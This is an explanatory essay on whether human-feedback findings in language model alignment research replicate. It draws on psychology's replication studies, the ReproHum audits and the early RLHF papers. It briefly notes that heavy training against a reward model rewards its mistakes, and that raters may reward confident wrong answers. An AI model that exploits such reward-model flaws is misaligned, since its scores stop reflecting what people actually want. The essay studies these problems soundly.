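# How reproducible are human feedback findings in language model alignment research

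## Human feedback studies and the replication standards of psychology

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of their responses. People compare responses and pick the better one, and training pushes the model toward the kind of response they picked. Researchers also use such comparisons to evaluate the result, by showing people responses from two models and counting which model's responses they pick more often.

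The people who compare answers are called raters, annotators or labellers. Many are paid contractors or crowdsourced workers, and a study may employ only a few dozen. A claim that "people prefer" one model's answers therefore rests on a sample of human behaviour, as a claim in psychology does. In the 2010s, psychologists repeated published experiments with new participants and found that many of the results did not replicate. Human feedback studies raise the same question of whether a new group of raters would produce the same result.

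Human choices are no longer the only source of such training data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; November 2026 edition) describes RLHF as one part of a longer "post-training" process in which language models now supply some of the feedback. Lambert writes that academic work finds model-generated preference data about as good as human data, but that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability document released with the model, lists preference selection among the jobs that crowd workers do for the company.

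### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the method to train a model that summarises Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to train OpenAI's InstructGPT to follow many kinds of instructions, and their recipe became standard. To get a starting model, the team had people write good answers to prompts and trained an existing language model to imitate them. They then used raters' choices to train it further, in three steps.

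The first step is collecting choices. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, after a screening test, and showed them prompts with several responses to each. In the simplest version of the task, a rater sees two responses and marks the better one. The OpenAI raters ranked four to nine at a time, which is quicker because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Those comparisons are not independent evidence, since they all come from one person looking at one prompt. When the team shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, their reward model overfitted (it learned the quirks of its examples) after a single pass through the data.

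That reward model is the second step. It is a language model that its developers have altered to read a prompt and a response and put out one number, a prediction of how much raters would like the response. To fit it, they need a rule that links numbers to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(-1)) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%.

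To fit the reward model, the training program adjusts it to lower the average penalty over many pairs. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the response the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

The formula doesn't distinguish between two situations that matter for replication. A prediction of 73% could mean that every rater leans toward A but wavers, or that 73% of raters firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. A new set of raters will give much the same result in the first case, but in the second the result depends on which raters are recruited. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the usual formal account, which assumes a human whose desires match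 some reward function, plus random noise, and warn that reality departs from it in several ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, treats the choices as judgments rather than ground truth, since two reasonable raters may disagree and a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

The third step doesn't use raters. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and too much training against it rewards its mistakes. A later alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

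### Three kinds of finding

Some findings are about what raters like in a response and how often they agree. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the raters who supplied their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is well above the 50% expected from random choices but well short of consensus. To replicate such a finding, a researcher recruits new raters, gives them the same instructions and comparable items (the prompts and responses they judge), and checks whether the same pattern appears. The OpenAI team came close to this when they hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test. Members of that group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. This result counts slightly against the idea that screening makes raters more consistent, though the two groups may not have faced equally hard comparisons.

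Other findings are about how much a change of data or method improves a reward model's predictions or a language model's performance. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. They repeated this with three seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices correctly for raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% for the raters left out. Even within one screened team, changing the raters lowered accuracy by nearly three points, a larger difference than the single point by which a new method might beat an old one.

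Fully replicating a training gain requires collecting new choices from raters and training again, preferably with several seeds. Retraining on the old choices with a new seed takes less work, but it only shows whether the gain was partly due to luck in the training run, not whether other raters' choices would have produced it.

The best-known findings compare finished models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's response. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points. When the team gave GPT-3 a prompt containing worked examples, the figure dropped to 71%, so the result depended a good deal on how they prompted GPT-3. A replication compares the same two models using new raters and new prompts. The OpenAI team partly did this with a second group of raters, who preferred InstructGPT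 at about the same rate as the first. This is decent evidence that the original 40 raters were not unusual, but weaker evidence about other people, because both groups came through the same vendors and worked for the same researchers.

### Chance, effect size and power

Suppose 100 raters each compare one pair of responses from models A and B, and 61 choose A. If raters in general had no preference, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 3.5% of the time. That 3.5% is the p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme when there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is false, because that probability also depends on how plausible the finding was beforehand.

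An effect size measures the size of a difference. Here it is a win rate of 61%, or 11 points above an even split. Psychologists often convert their effects to a correlation coefficient, r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so an r of 0.25 means they share about 6% and an r of 0.10 means they share 1%.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If model A's true win rate against model B is 55%, a study with 100 independent comparisons reaches significance only if at least 61 favour A, which happens about 13% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, the chance of reaching significance rises to about 88%.

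Low power also inflates the effects that reach significance. A study of 100 comparisons finds A significantly ahead only if A wins at least 61% of them, although the true rate is 55%. If researchers publish only the significant results, readers see an advantage more than twice its real size, and anyone who repeats the study will probably find a smaller advantage or none. Analytic flexibility makes this worse, because a researcher who can decide after seeing the data which raters to exclude, which question to report or when to stop collecting has several chances to reach significance at the 5% level.

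### What happened in psychology

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three major psychology journals. The 270 contributors used the original materials where they could get them, sought the original authors' review of each protocol, and registered the protocol publicly before running the study. Of the 97 original studies that had reported a positive result, 35 (36%) produced a significant result in the same direction when repeated. The average effect fell by about half, from an r of 0.403 to 0.197.

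Small samples in the repeats do not easily explain this. Their average power was 92%, so the collaboration expected about 89 successes if all the original effects were real and accurately estimated. That expectation depends heavily on accurate estimates, because power was calculated for the effects as first reported. If the first report was inflated, the repeat had less power to detect the true effect than calculated.

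Replication success also varied by field. A quarter of the social psychology effects were significant again when replicated, compared with half of those in cognitive psychology. The collaboration pointed out that cognitive experiments more often test the same participant under each condition, which tends to give more statistical power for the same number of people. A rater who compares two models' responses side by side similarly judges both conditions, which is some reason to expect human feedback findings to replicate better than those in social psychology. Effects with stronger original evidence also replicated more often, and surprising effects less often. This pattern suggests that an 85% win rate is fairly safe to rely on, but a 53% win rate is not.

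Brian Nosek, one of the project's leaders, told a press conference covered by The Psychologist that the result "isn't a pessimistic story," since a research community had volunteered to check its own work.

The much larger SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) followed, with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The main results came out in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data. They found a statistically significant effect with the original pattern for 55% of the claims. The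 figure was 49% when each paper was weighted equally, and also 49% for psychology papers alone. The median effect size was r = 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect.

Those percentages depend heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect lay inside the repeat's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with the new data. A repeat that finds a real but clearly smaller effect fails that test. The highest rate came from pooling the old and new data and checking whether the combined result was significant, which counts the original result toward its own confirmation. Studies of human raters have the same problem. If a study reports a 60%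 win rate and a repeat finds a statistically significant 54%, the finding has replicated on one criterion and may have failed on another, so saying that it replicated means little without specifying the criterion.

### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Barba (2018) surveyed publications in different fields and found that some use "reproduce" for rerunning the same methods on the same data and "replicate" for an independent study with new data or methods, while others do the reverse. The 2015 psychology project had "reproducibility" in its title although its members collected new data. SCORE's organisers fixed three separate meanings, which the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) sets out. The table gives each meaning with an example from human feedback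 and the SCORE result.

| Check | What it involves | Example with raters | SCORE result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same data, same analysis | Recalculating a win rate from the released ratings | 74% of 143 papers at least approximately, 54% precisely |
| Robustness | Same data, other defensible analyses | Counting ties differently, or leaving out careless raters | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 34% closely matched the original effect size |
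| Replication | Same question, new data | Running the comparison again with new raters | 49% of 164 papers |

The SCORE teams found that reproduction was usually impossible, because data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers they examined. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. According to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, the share of sampled journals that require data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

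To test robustness, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data behind each of 100 papers. About a quarter of their analyses found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction from the original. The three checks were only weakly related to one another, so a win rate that anyone can recalculate from the released ratings may still fail to replicate with new raters.

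Replication alone does not settle how to interpret a finding. Tyner and colleagues warn that a failed replication does not prove the original wrong, since it can miss a real effect by chance or differ from the original study in some way nobody noticed. They add that a successful replication can share the original's faulty measure. Human feedback studies are highly vulnerable to this second problem. If raters reliably prefer confident answers, every replication will confirm that preference, but a researcher will still be wrong to read it as evidence of accuracy.

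The 49% figure is also not a forecast for human feedback research, because the SCORE sample came from relatively prominent social science journals, included only positive claims and stopped at 2018. Readers can still apply psychology's replication standards to any study that relies on human judgments.

### Five standards

- An adequate sample. The study needs enough raters and enough items to detect the smallest difference that would matter. A count of comparisons overstates the sample when each rater supplies dozens of them.
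- Full reporting. Readers need to know how the researchers recruited and paid the raters, what instructions the raters read and which ratings the analysts threw out, and they need the individual ratings in a form they can re-analyse. Instructions are easy to overlook. Casper and colleagues called them a second layer of arbitrary choice, and in 2023 knew of no public research on their effects.
- A fixed analysis plan. The researchers settle the hypothesis, the exclusions, the statistical test and the criterion of success before the data come in, and preregistration (filing the plan publicly) lets others check that they kept to it.
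- Replication on a new sample. At a minimum this means different raters, and a different research team is better.
- A stated population. The authors say whose preferences they have measured and claim no more than that. Ouyang and colleagues were candid here: they wrote that their method aligned the model with "a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers. By Casper and colleagues' account, roughly half of those raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old.

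## Audits of published papers: what is reported and what is missing

Full reporting is the easiest of these standards to check, because an auditor needs only the paper and any material posted with it. The ReproHum project, led by Anya Belz with Ehud Reiter and Craig Thomson, audited papers this way while choosing experiments for more than 20 partner laboratories to repeat. ReproHum studies natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems to summarise, translate and write text. Most of the papers it audited predate the spread of RLHF, but they use the same kind of evidence, people's judgments of the output of competing systems.

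### What an outsider can find out

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, searched papers published from 2018 to 2022 at the ACL conference, one of the main NLP venues, and in the journal TACL for the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They found 177 papers and excluded 61, most of which had no new human evaluation of a system's output. Nine needed specialist raters such as doctors or followed raters over a long period, and six would have cost more than about $2,000 in payments to raters. That cost limit would also exclude a collection of tens of thousands of paid comparisons, such as RLHF developers use, however well it was documented.

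For the remaining 116 papers, the team tried to establish 22 properties of each experiment, such as how many raters took part, how many judged each item and whether they had any training. The papers and their supplements supplied enough information in about 5% of cases. The team then emailed each paper's authors up to three times. Authors replied for 45 papers and supplied enough detail for 20, which raised the share to 17% (the abstract rounds this to about 20%). A companion paper, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), put the share at 13%, which matches the 15 papers whose experiments had no property left unclear.

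Authors who replied but could not help had usually left a position, often as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Authors who did not reply may still have had their materials, so the 17% is a fair estimate of what a determined outsider could obtain but probably an underestimate of what still existed.

Belz and colleagues checked the 5% figure on 20 papers drawn at random from a larger set of 631. This time they used only public information, and looked for the outputs raters saw and the form they filled in. One of the 20 papers supplied both. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%, so the check confirms that the share is low but doesn't give a precise estimate.

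Most of the missing details are about the raters. In all 26 experiments reported by those 20 papers, the auditors could identify the dataset, the language and the quality being judged. They could find the total number of raters in only 14 experiments. They could tell in three experiments whether raters had instructions beyond the basics, and in one whether raters had a training session.

The larger sample of 116 papers has the same weakness. Of these, 59 did not make clear how many raters they used, so nobody can check whether the number was adequate. Of the 57 that did, 27 used fewer than five.

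These audits apply imperfectly to preference studies. Of the 28 experiments that ReproHum examined with the authors' help, 20 had raters score outputs one at a time, whereas RLHF relies on comparisons. But a description of the raters and their instructions is just as necessary in comparison studies.

### Flaws that appeared when researchers opened the files

ReproHum chose six experiments to repeat and, while setting them up, compared the authors' files with the published accounts. Belz and colleagues found flaws in five of the six. Errors in one set of published figures made systems look better or worse than the ratings showed. In other cases, the number of items in the paper did not match the files, or the raters had done very unequal amounts of work although the paper described equal shares. One team randomised the order of items incorrectly. Another combined conflicting judgments by favouring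 a particular rater instead of taking an average, as is usual.

The worst case of unprincipled exclusion involved attention checks, which are questions meant to catch raters who are not reading. The researchers checked only some raters, and barred those who failed from doing more but kept their earlier work. The researchers could no longer say exactly what the checks had been. Nobody can repeat such a procedure, and it leaves ample room for analytic flexibility.

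*Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* (Reiter, 2024) later summarised a paper Reiter wrote with Thomson and Belz, which reported flaws in every experiment the project tried to repeat. The newly reported flaws included bugs that showed raters the wrong texts, clumsy interfaces that led raters to enter answers they did not intend, inappropriate removal of outliers, and the exposure of crowd workers' identification codes. These flaws can occur without bad faith, and Reiter attributes them to a research culture that puts too little weight on careful execution.

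Peer review is unlikely to catch such mistakes. Reviewers usually have no access to the code or the interface, and seldom have time to check data files even when authors attach them. Reiter cites a 2020 study by Carlisle of papers submitted to a medical journal. Carlisle judged 1% to be worthless from reading the papers alone, and 26% when the detailed data was available.

Reiter suspects that a similar exercise in NLP would find at least as many fatally flawed experiments, but the ReproHum experiments are too few to show whether this is true. They also come from authors who had kept their files and were willing to share them, and those authors are probably more careful than average. The team did not name the flawed papers, to protect their authors' reputations, so readers cannot tell which published results the errors affect.

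### The founding human feedback papers

Three papers from 2020 to 2022 set the pattern for human feedback research. Two are the OpenAI studies behind the Reddit summariser and InstructGPT. The third, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), describes the training of an early assistant at Anthropic. Raters held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Some chose the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful one.

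| | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | At least 21 (the number who answered a survey) | About 40, plus a second group used as a check | About 30 regulars, plus a wider group who mainly did red-teaming |
| Selection | Paid training, then minimum speed and agreement with researchers | Screening test that included agreement with researchers | Mainly the quality and variety of their conversations |
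| Comparisons | 64,832 | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts, with 6 to 36 pairs in each | About 162,000 |
| Agreement | 72% between raters; 77% with researchers on a subset | 72.6% between raters | About 63% between raters and researchers |
| Ratings per item | Usually one | Mostly one | One, from the person in the conversation |
| Uncertainty | Error bars of one standard error | 95% confidence intervals | None beside the headline win rate of 57% |
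| Released | The comparisons and the evaluation ratings | Model responses on public test sets, and the raters' instructions | Helpfulness comparisons, with the red-teaming ones promised |

All three papers report far more about their raters than the typical paper in the ReproHum audit. For example, none of the 28 experiments that ReproHum examined closely included a training session for raters, while OpenAI trained its raters and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

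The table also shows that a large dataset can come from only a few people. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of responses to about 830 training prompts per contractor. Early in Bai and colleagues' work, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. If those 20 had unusual preferences, collecting another 100,000 comparisons from them would not have revealed it.

Agreement rates are harder to compare than they look, because they depend on how often two people would match by guessing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a forerunner of the summarisation study, reports that its authors agreed with raters from the data-labelling company Scale AI 46% of the time on summaries. That sounds worse than a coin toss, but guessing would have matched only 25% of the time in that task. A simple correction puts the figures on one scale:

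$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

These agreement rates can be corrected for chance, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Guessing gives 25% in the 2019 study, so its 46% becomes (0.46 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.28. Guessing gives 50% in the other two studies, so the 77% in the summarisation study becomes 0.54 and the 63% that Bai and colleagues reported becomes 0.26. Anthropic's raters therefore matched its researchers about as well as the 2019 raters had matched OpenAI's. OpenAI had found the 2019 result poor enough to change how it recruited and supervised raters.

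Rater selection explains part of the gap. For both later studies, OpenAI hired or kept raters partly because they agreed with its researchers, which raises measured agreement. Anthropic did not select on agreement and largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Its data may be a noisier measure of what the researchers wanted but a better sample of what untrained people prefer. A replication that recruits raters without the same selection would measure a different population.

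Agreement rates also depend on how difficult the comparisons are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison. Bai and colleagues suspected that the roughly 320 examples behind their 63% agreement rate were a poor sample, because their reward model also did worse on them. An agreement rate is therefore hard to use as a benchmark for a replication if the paper doesn't describe the items.

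All three teams usually collected one rating per item. OpenAI's summarisation team found that taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they preferred to cover more comparisons for the same money. That was a reasonable choice for training, since their attempts to filter out less reliable ratings generally made the reward model worse. But with a single rating, an auditor cannot tell a careless answer from a considered disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that repeated ratings could have shown where their contractors disagreed, and gave cost as the reason for not collecting them.

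How each team handled near-ties also affects what others can learn from the data. Bai and colleagues let raters say how strongly they preferred a response, then left the weakest preferences out of the dataset and gave the rest equal weight. New raters would be most likely to disagree with the original raters on the omitted comparisons, so a replication that uses only the retained comparisons will probably look more successful than one that uses them all.

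Papers also varied in how they reported uncertainty. Error bars of one standard error show roughly a 68% interval, so a reader who mistakes them for a 95% interval will think the estimate is about twice as precise as it is. In their summary of results, Bai and colleagues reported that raters preferred the trained assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time. They gave no interval there, but warned against reading the figure as a measure of performance on real tasks.

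The demographic figures are less reliable than they appear. The nationalities and ages that Casper and colleagues quoted for OpenAI's raters come from a voluntary survey that 19 of about 40 people answered. All three surveys were anonymous, which protects the raters but also prevents anyone from linking a rater's background to their choices.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a more recent academic study, is an example of fuller reporting. It uses a language model to judge how well AI assistants support their users' agency. To check that judge, the researchers preregistered a study in which 468 people from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific assessed 900 responses. Each response received 5.2 assessments on average, so each person made only about ten. The agreement between one rater and the average of the others was 0.320 (confidence interval 0.296 to 0.344), on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's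 model o3 agreed better with the average rater, at 0.583.

The researchers interpreted this as support for the model judge and attributed the disagreements partly to the raters' limited knowledge and time. Another possible explanation is that people disagree about the question itself, in which case a judge that tracks the average hides their disagreement. Readers can compare these explanations only because several people rated each response. The study collected about 4,700 assessments, under 3% of the number of comparisons at Anthropic, so repeated ratings are much more affordable for an evaluation than for a training set.

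### Which gaps prevent a repeat

When ReproHum wrote to authors, it asked first for the outputs that raters had seen and the form they had filled in. Sixteen of the authors who replied could not send these. A new team that lacks either one is running a new study on the same topic, not repeating the original. Without the outputs, the team has to generate new ones, and a different result might come from those rather than from the raters. Without the form, it has to guess the exact question raters were asked.

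Other gaps delay a reproduction without preventing it. *ReproHum #0124-03* (Mahamood, 2024) describes an attempt to repeat a 2018 experiment in which 60 people rated the clarity of short texts. The original authors had posted the code for their website but not the structure of the database behind it. This could have ended the attempt, but Mahamood reconstructed the database by trial and error. The team also could not find the order in which raters had seen the items, so they shuffled them. Mahamood found the code for the original lists only while writing the report, in a file for computing statistics.

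Mahamood also did not know what the first team had paid, which raters it had admitted or which software versions it had used. A new team can still run the study with a fair wage and current software, but if the results differ, nobody can rule out any of these unknowns as the cause.

The founding papers differ in whether new raters can repeat the original judgments. OpenAI released the summaries its raters judged in 2020, so new raters could judge the same ones. The InstructGPT release did not include the prompts and responses behind the paper's win rates, so an outsider cannot show the same pairs to new people. Anthropic's helpfulness conversations are available, but the original raters judged answers to their own questions, and a new rater may not know what the person asking wanted.

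Even complete files would not fully record how the data were collected, because the conditions kept changing. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions during the project. They also told raters to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Bai and colleagues gave raters guidance over Slack every day, replaced the models about weekly in the last phase, and let the group of raters change. They warned that better raters might account for some of the apparent gain from their newer training method.

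The summarisation team had a good check for this kind of drift. In most batches of work, it included comparisons between the same two sources, an early model and the human-written summaries, and tracked whether raters' preference between them changed. The preference stayed roughly constant. Such a check takes little effort, and it gives later teams a fixed reference for comparing their own raters.

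### Remedies and their uptake

The most detailed remedy is the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a template that Anastasia Shimorina and Belz published in 2022. Researchers use it to record details such as how many items and raters the experiment had, what answers raters could give and what quality they judged. Mahamood completed one, and ReproHum keeps the sheets from its repeat experiments in a public repository. Both examples come from within ReproHum, which Belz leads and whose common procedure requires the sheet, so they are little evidence of whether other researchers will complete one.

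Belz and colleagues also found that authors filling in the datasheet may believe they have covered every item when their description is too general for an outsider to follow. They suggest asking a third party to fill in the sheet from the paper to see where that person gets stuck, though they admit that this adds work.

Checklists require relatively little of authors and reach many of them. In 2023, ACL used the Responsible NLP Checklist to ask authors whether they had reported the full text of the instructions, how they recruited raters and what they paid. These questions cover details that ReproHum found missing, but most of the audited papers predate the checklist, so they can't show whether it helps. The checklist also doesn't prevent faulty interfaces or mistyped results. To avoid those, Reiter recommends piloting the interface and generating tables directly from the data. *(Mostly)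 Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems* (Thomson and Belz, 2024) goes further and argues for automating as much of the experiment as is practical, because many mistakes come from manual steps.

Reiter doubts that the big NLP conferences will do much, because they have too many papers to review in too little time. Journals could have specialists check interfaces and statistics, as medical journals do for statistics, and could host discussion boards where readers raise problems after publication. At present, a reader who spots a gap can only write to the authors, which ReproHum found often fails.

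Companies that train models with RLHF do not have to submit their work to a journal. In 2023, Casper and colleagues proposed auditing and disclosure standards for them, arguing that publishing certain details of the training process would make the companies easier to hold to account. Accountability is a broader goal than replication, but it can require less detail. A regulator may need to know only how a company chose its raters, while a scientist repeating the work also needs the items and the individual ratings.

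### Why companies withhold details

Some authors who could not help ReproHum worked in commercial research groups and cited business reasons, which Belz and colleagues do not specify. One likely reason is the competitive advantage that preference data gives, which Lambert describes. Companies can also ask raters to keep their work secret. In its 2022 red-teaming instructions, Anthropic told workers that the project was confidential and that they should not share any details.

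Customers' privacy is another obstacle to publishing the data. Most of the prompts in OpenAI's comparison data came from people using its models. OpenAI had told them it might train on what they wrote, but agreeing to that doesn't imply consent to publication. OpenAI also filtered personal information out of the training prompts, though filters can miss some of it. Privacy is a weaker reason for withholding the number of raters, the selection rule or the number of ratings per item, since none of these identifies anyone.

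Commercial motives do not always prevent the release of human feedback data. When Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness comparisons in 2022, they wrote that they hoped such releases would become standard practice.

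## Repeating published human evaluations with new raters

ReproHum's repeats of published experiments are language research's closest equivalent to psychology's multi-lab replications. Its partner labs recruited new raters, gave them the original task and compared the results with the published ones. They reported their findings at ReproNLP, an event where several teams work on a common problem and publish together (a "shared task"). It ran in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and its organisers expect 2025 to be the last.

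### The protocol

ReproHum defined an experiment narrowly, as ratings of one quality on one dataset. For example, Hosking and Lapata (2021) asked raters about the meaning, wording and fluency of their paraphrasing system's output, and ReproHum repeated only the question about meaning. This saved money but may have changed the task slightly. In *ReproHum #0043-4*, Lango, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) repeated a test of meeting summaries under several conditions. Raters who answered all the original questions gave higher scores than raters who answered only one, but with four raters in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant.

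The organisers planned for two labs to repeat each experiment. The labs worked from whatever files the original authors had been able to supply to the organisers. They sent any questions to a coordinator and could not contact the authors. They also could not discuss the work with each other, so neither could influence the other's result.

In 2023, the labs tried to copy the original experiments exactly. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) reports that they nevertheless fixed bugs in the original code differently, built different interfaces and recruited very different numbers of raters. In one translation experiment, one lab used the original software and the other used a Google spreadsheet. The results were so hard to compare that the organisers left them out of their totals.

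The organisers then gave up on exact copying. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) calls it "ultimately infeasible" and argues that a good evaluation should be robust to minor differences. From then on, when a detail was unclear, the labs drafted a solution, the ReproHum team moderated it and both labs used it. Allowing minor differences makes the test more useful for human feedback research, because people who rely on a published win rate want it to hold for users who never saw the original interface.

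### Comparing scores and comparing rankings

The organisers' main measure is CV*, the small-sample coefficient of variation. It expresses the spread of a system's scores across studies as a percentage of their average, with a correction for having only two or three scores. For two scores, a and b, it is almost exactly:

$$\text{CV*} \approx 100 \times \frac{|a-b|}{(a+b)/2}$$

Identical scores give 0. The calculation needs a scale that starts at zero, so scores on other scales have to be shifted first.

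Yao and colleagues (2022) built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Their raters gave its output an average of 4.71 for readability on a scale from 1 to 5. New raters at the University of Twente gave the same output 3.85. With the scale shifted to start at zero, the scores are 3.71 and 2.85. They differ by 0.86 and average 3.28, so CV* is about 26. That is medium reproducibility by the standard in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), which describes a CV* of up to about 10 as good and above about 30 as poor.

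However, the Twente raters also gave lower scores to a rival system (3.14 instead of 4.08) and to questions written by people (4.38 instead of 4.95). All three pairwise rankings stayed the same, so anyone using the study to choose a system would make the same choice. A team in Bucharest had repeated the same test in 2024 and got an average CV* of 4.79, and it also found the same pairwise rankings. Belz and Thomson consider pairwise rankings the most important result in many contexts.

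Rankings are a cruder measure than CV*, because a lead of 0.02 counts as much as a lead of 2, and guessing would reproduce about half of the pairwise rankings. But if one of two scores is zero, CV* is about 199 whatever the other score is. In an evaluation by Kasner and Dušek (2022), people counted repetitions in computer-written text. Three systems had 0 repetitions in the original and 9, 10 and 13 in the repeat, and all three got a CV* of 199.4.

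### The 2025 results

In 2025, eight teams reported repeats of six experiments. The original papers were by Bai and colleagues (2021, unrelated to the Anthropic paper), Hosking and Lapata, Yao and colleagues, Reif and colleagues (2022), Gu and colleagues (2022), and August and colleagues (2022).

| Original study | What raters judged | Raters in original / each repeat | Average CV* | Pairwise rankings upheld |
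|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai | Informativeness of summaries in a second language | 7 / 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata | Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | Unknown / 120 / 120 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 at both labs |
| Yao | Readability of questions and answers | 5 / 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif | Whether a rewritten sentence keeps the meaning | 6 / 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Gu | Overall quality of summaries | 4 / 4 / 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1 at one lab, 0 of 1 at the other |
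| August | Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 / 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

The two most successful repeats both used forced choices. Bai's raters picked the best and worst of four summaries, and a system's score was the share of times its summary was picked as best minus the share picked as worst. The human-written summaries scored 0.26 in the original and 0.25 in the repeat, while the weakest system scored -0.18 and -0.19. No other human evaluation in ReproNLP has had a lower CV*.

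Hosking and Lapata's raters chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to a question. For one of the two repeats, described in *ReproHum*, Arvan and Parde (2025) moved the task from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk, to Prolific, admitted raters from two more countries and paid a higher hourly rate. Each of the four systems was compared with others in 1,800 judgments. Raters chose the strongest system's paraphrase in 78.5% of its judgments and the weakest's in 27.5%, and every difference between systems was statistically significant. The other lab found the same order, so this result does not depend on a particular platform or group of crowd workers.

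Forced choices remove disagreement caused by some raters scoring more harshly than others. Harsh raters can lower every system's score on a 1 to 5 scale, as they did at Twente, but this harshness doesn't affect which system they pick as better.

#### August and the choice of aggregation rule

August and colleagues had two raters check 300 computer-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. They reported the results under two rules, one counting a definition as wrong only if both raters found an error and the other if at least one did. *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in Bucharest with two doctoral students in psychology.

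| System | Both raters found an error: original | Repeat | At least one found an error: original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

In the original evaluation, the SVM reranker made the fewest errors and DExperts the most under either rule. In the repeat, GeDi narrowly did best under the stricter rule, and all three systems tied under the looser one. Using the looser rule lowered CV* from 58.71 to 39.46, an improvement, but also reduced the number of rankings upheld from one to none. Both rules are defensible, so a team without a fixed analysis plan could pick whichever gave the more convenient result.

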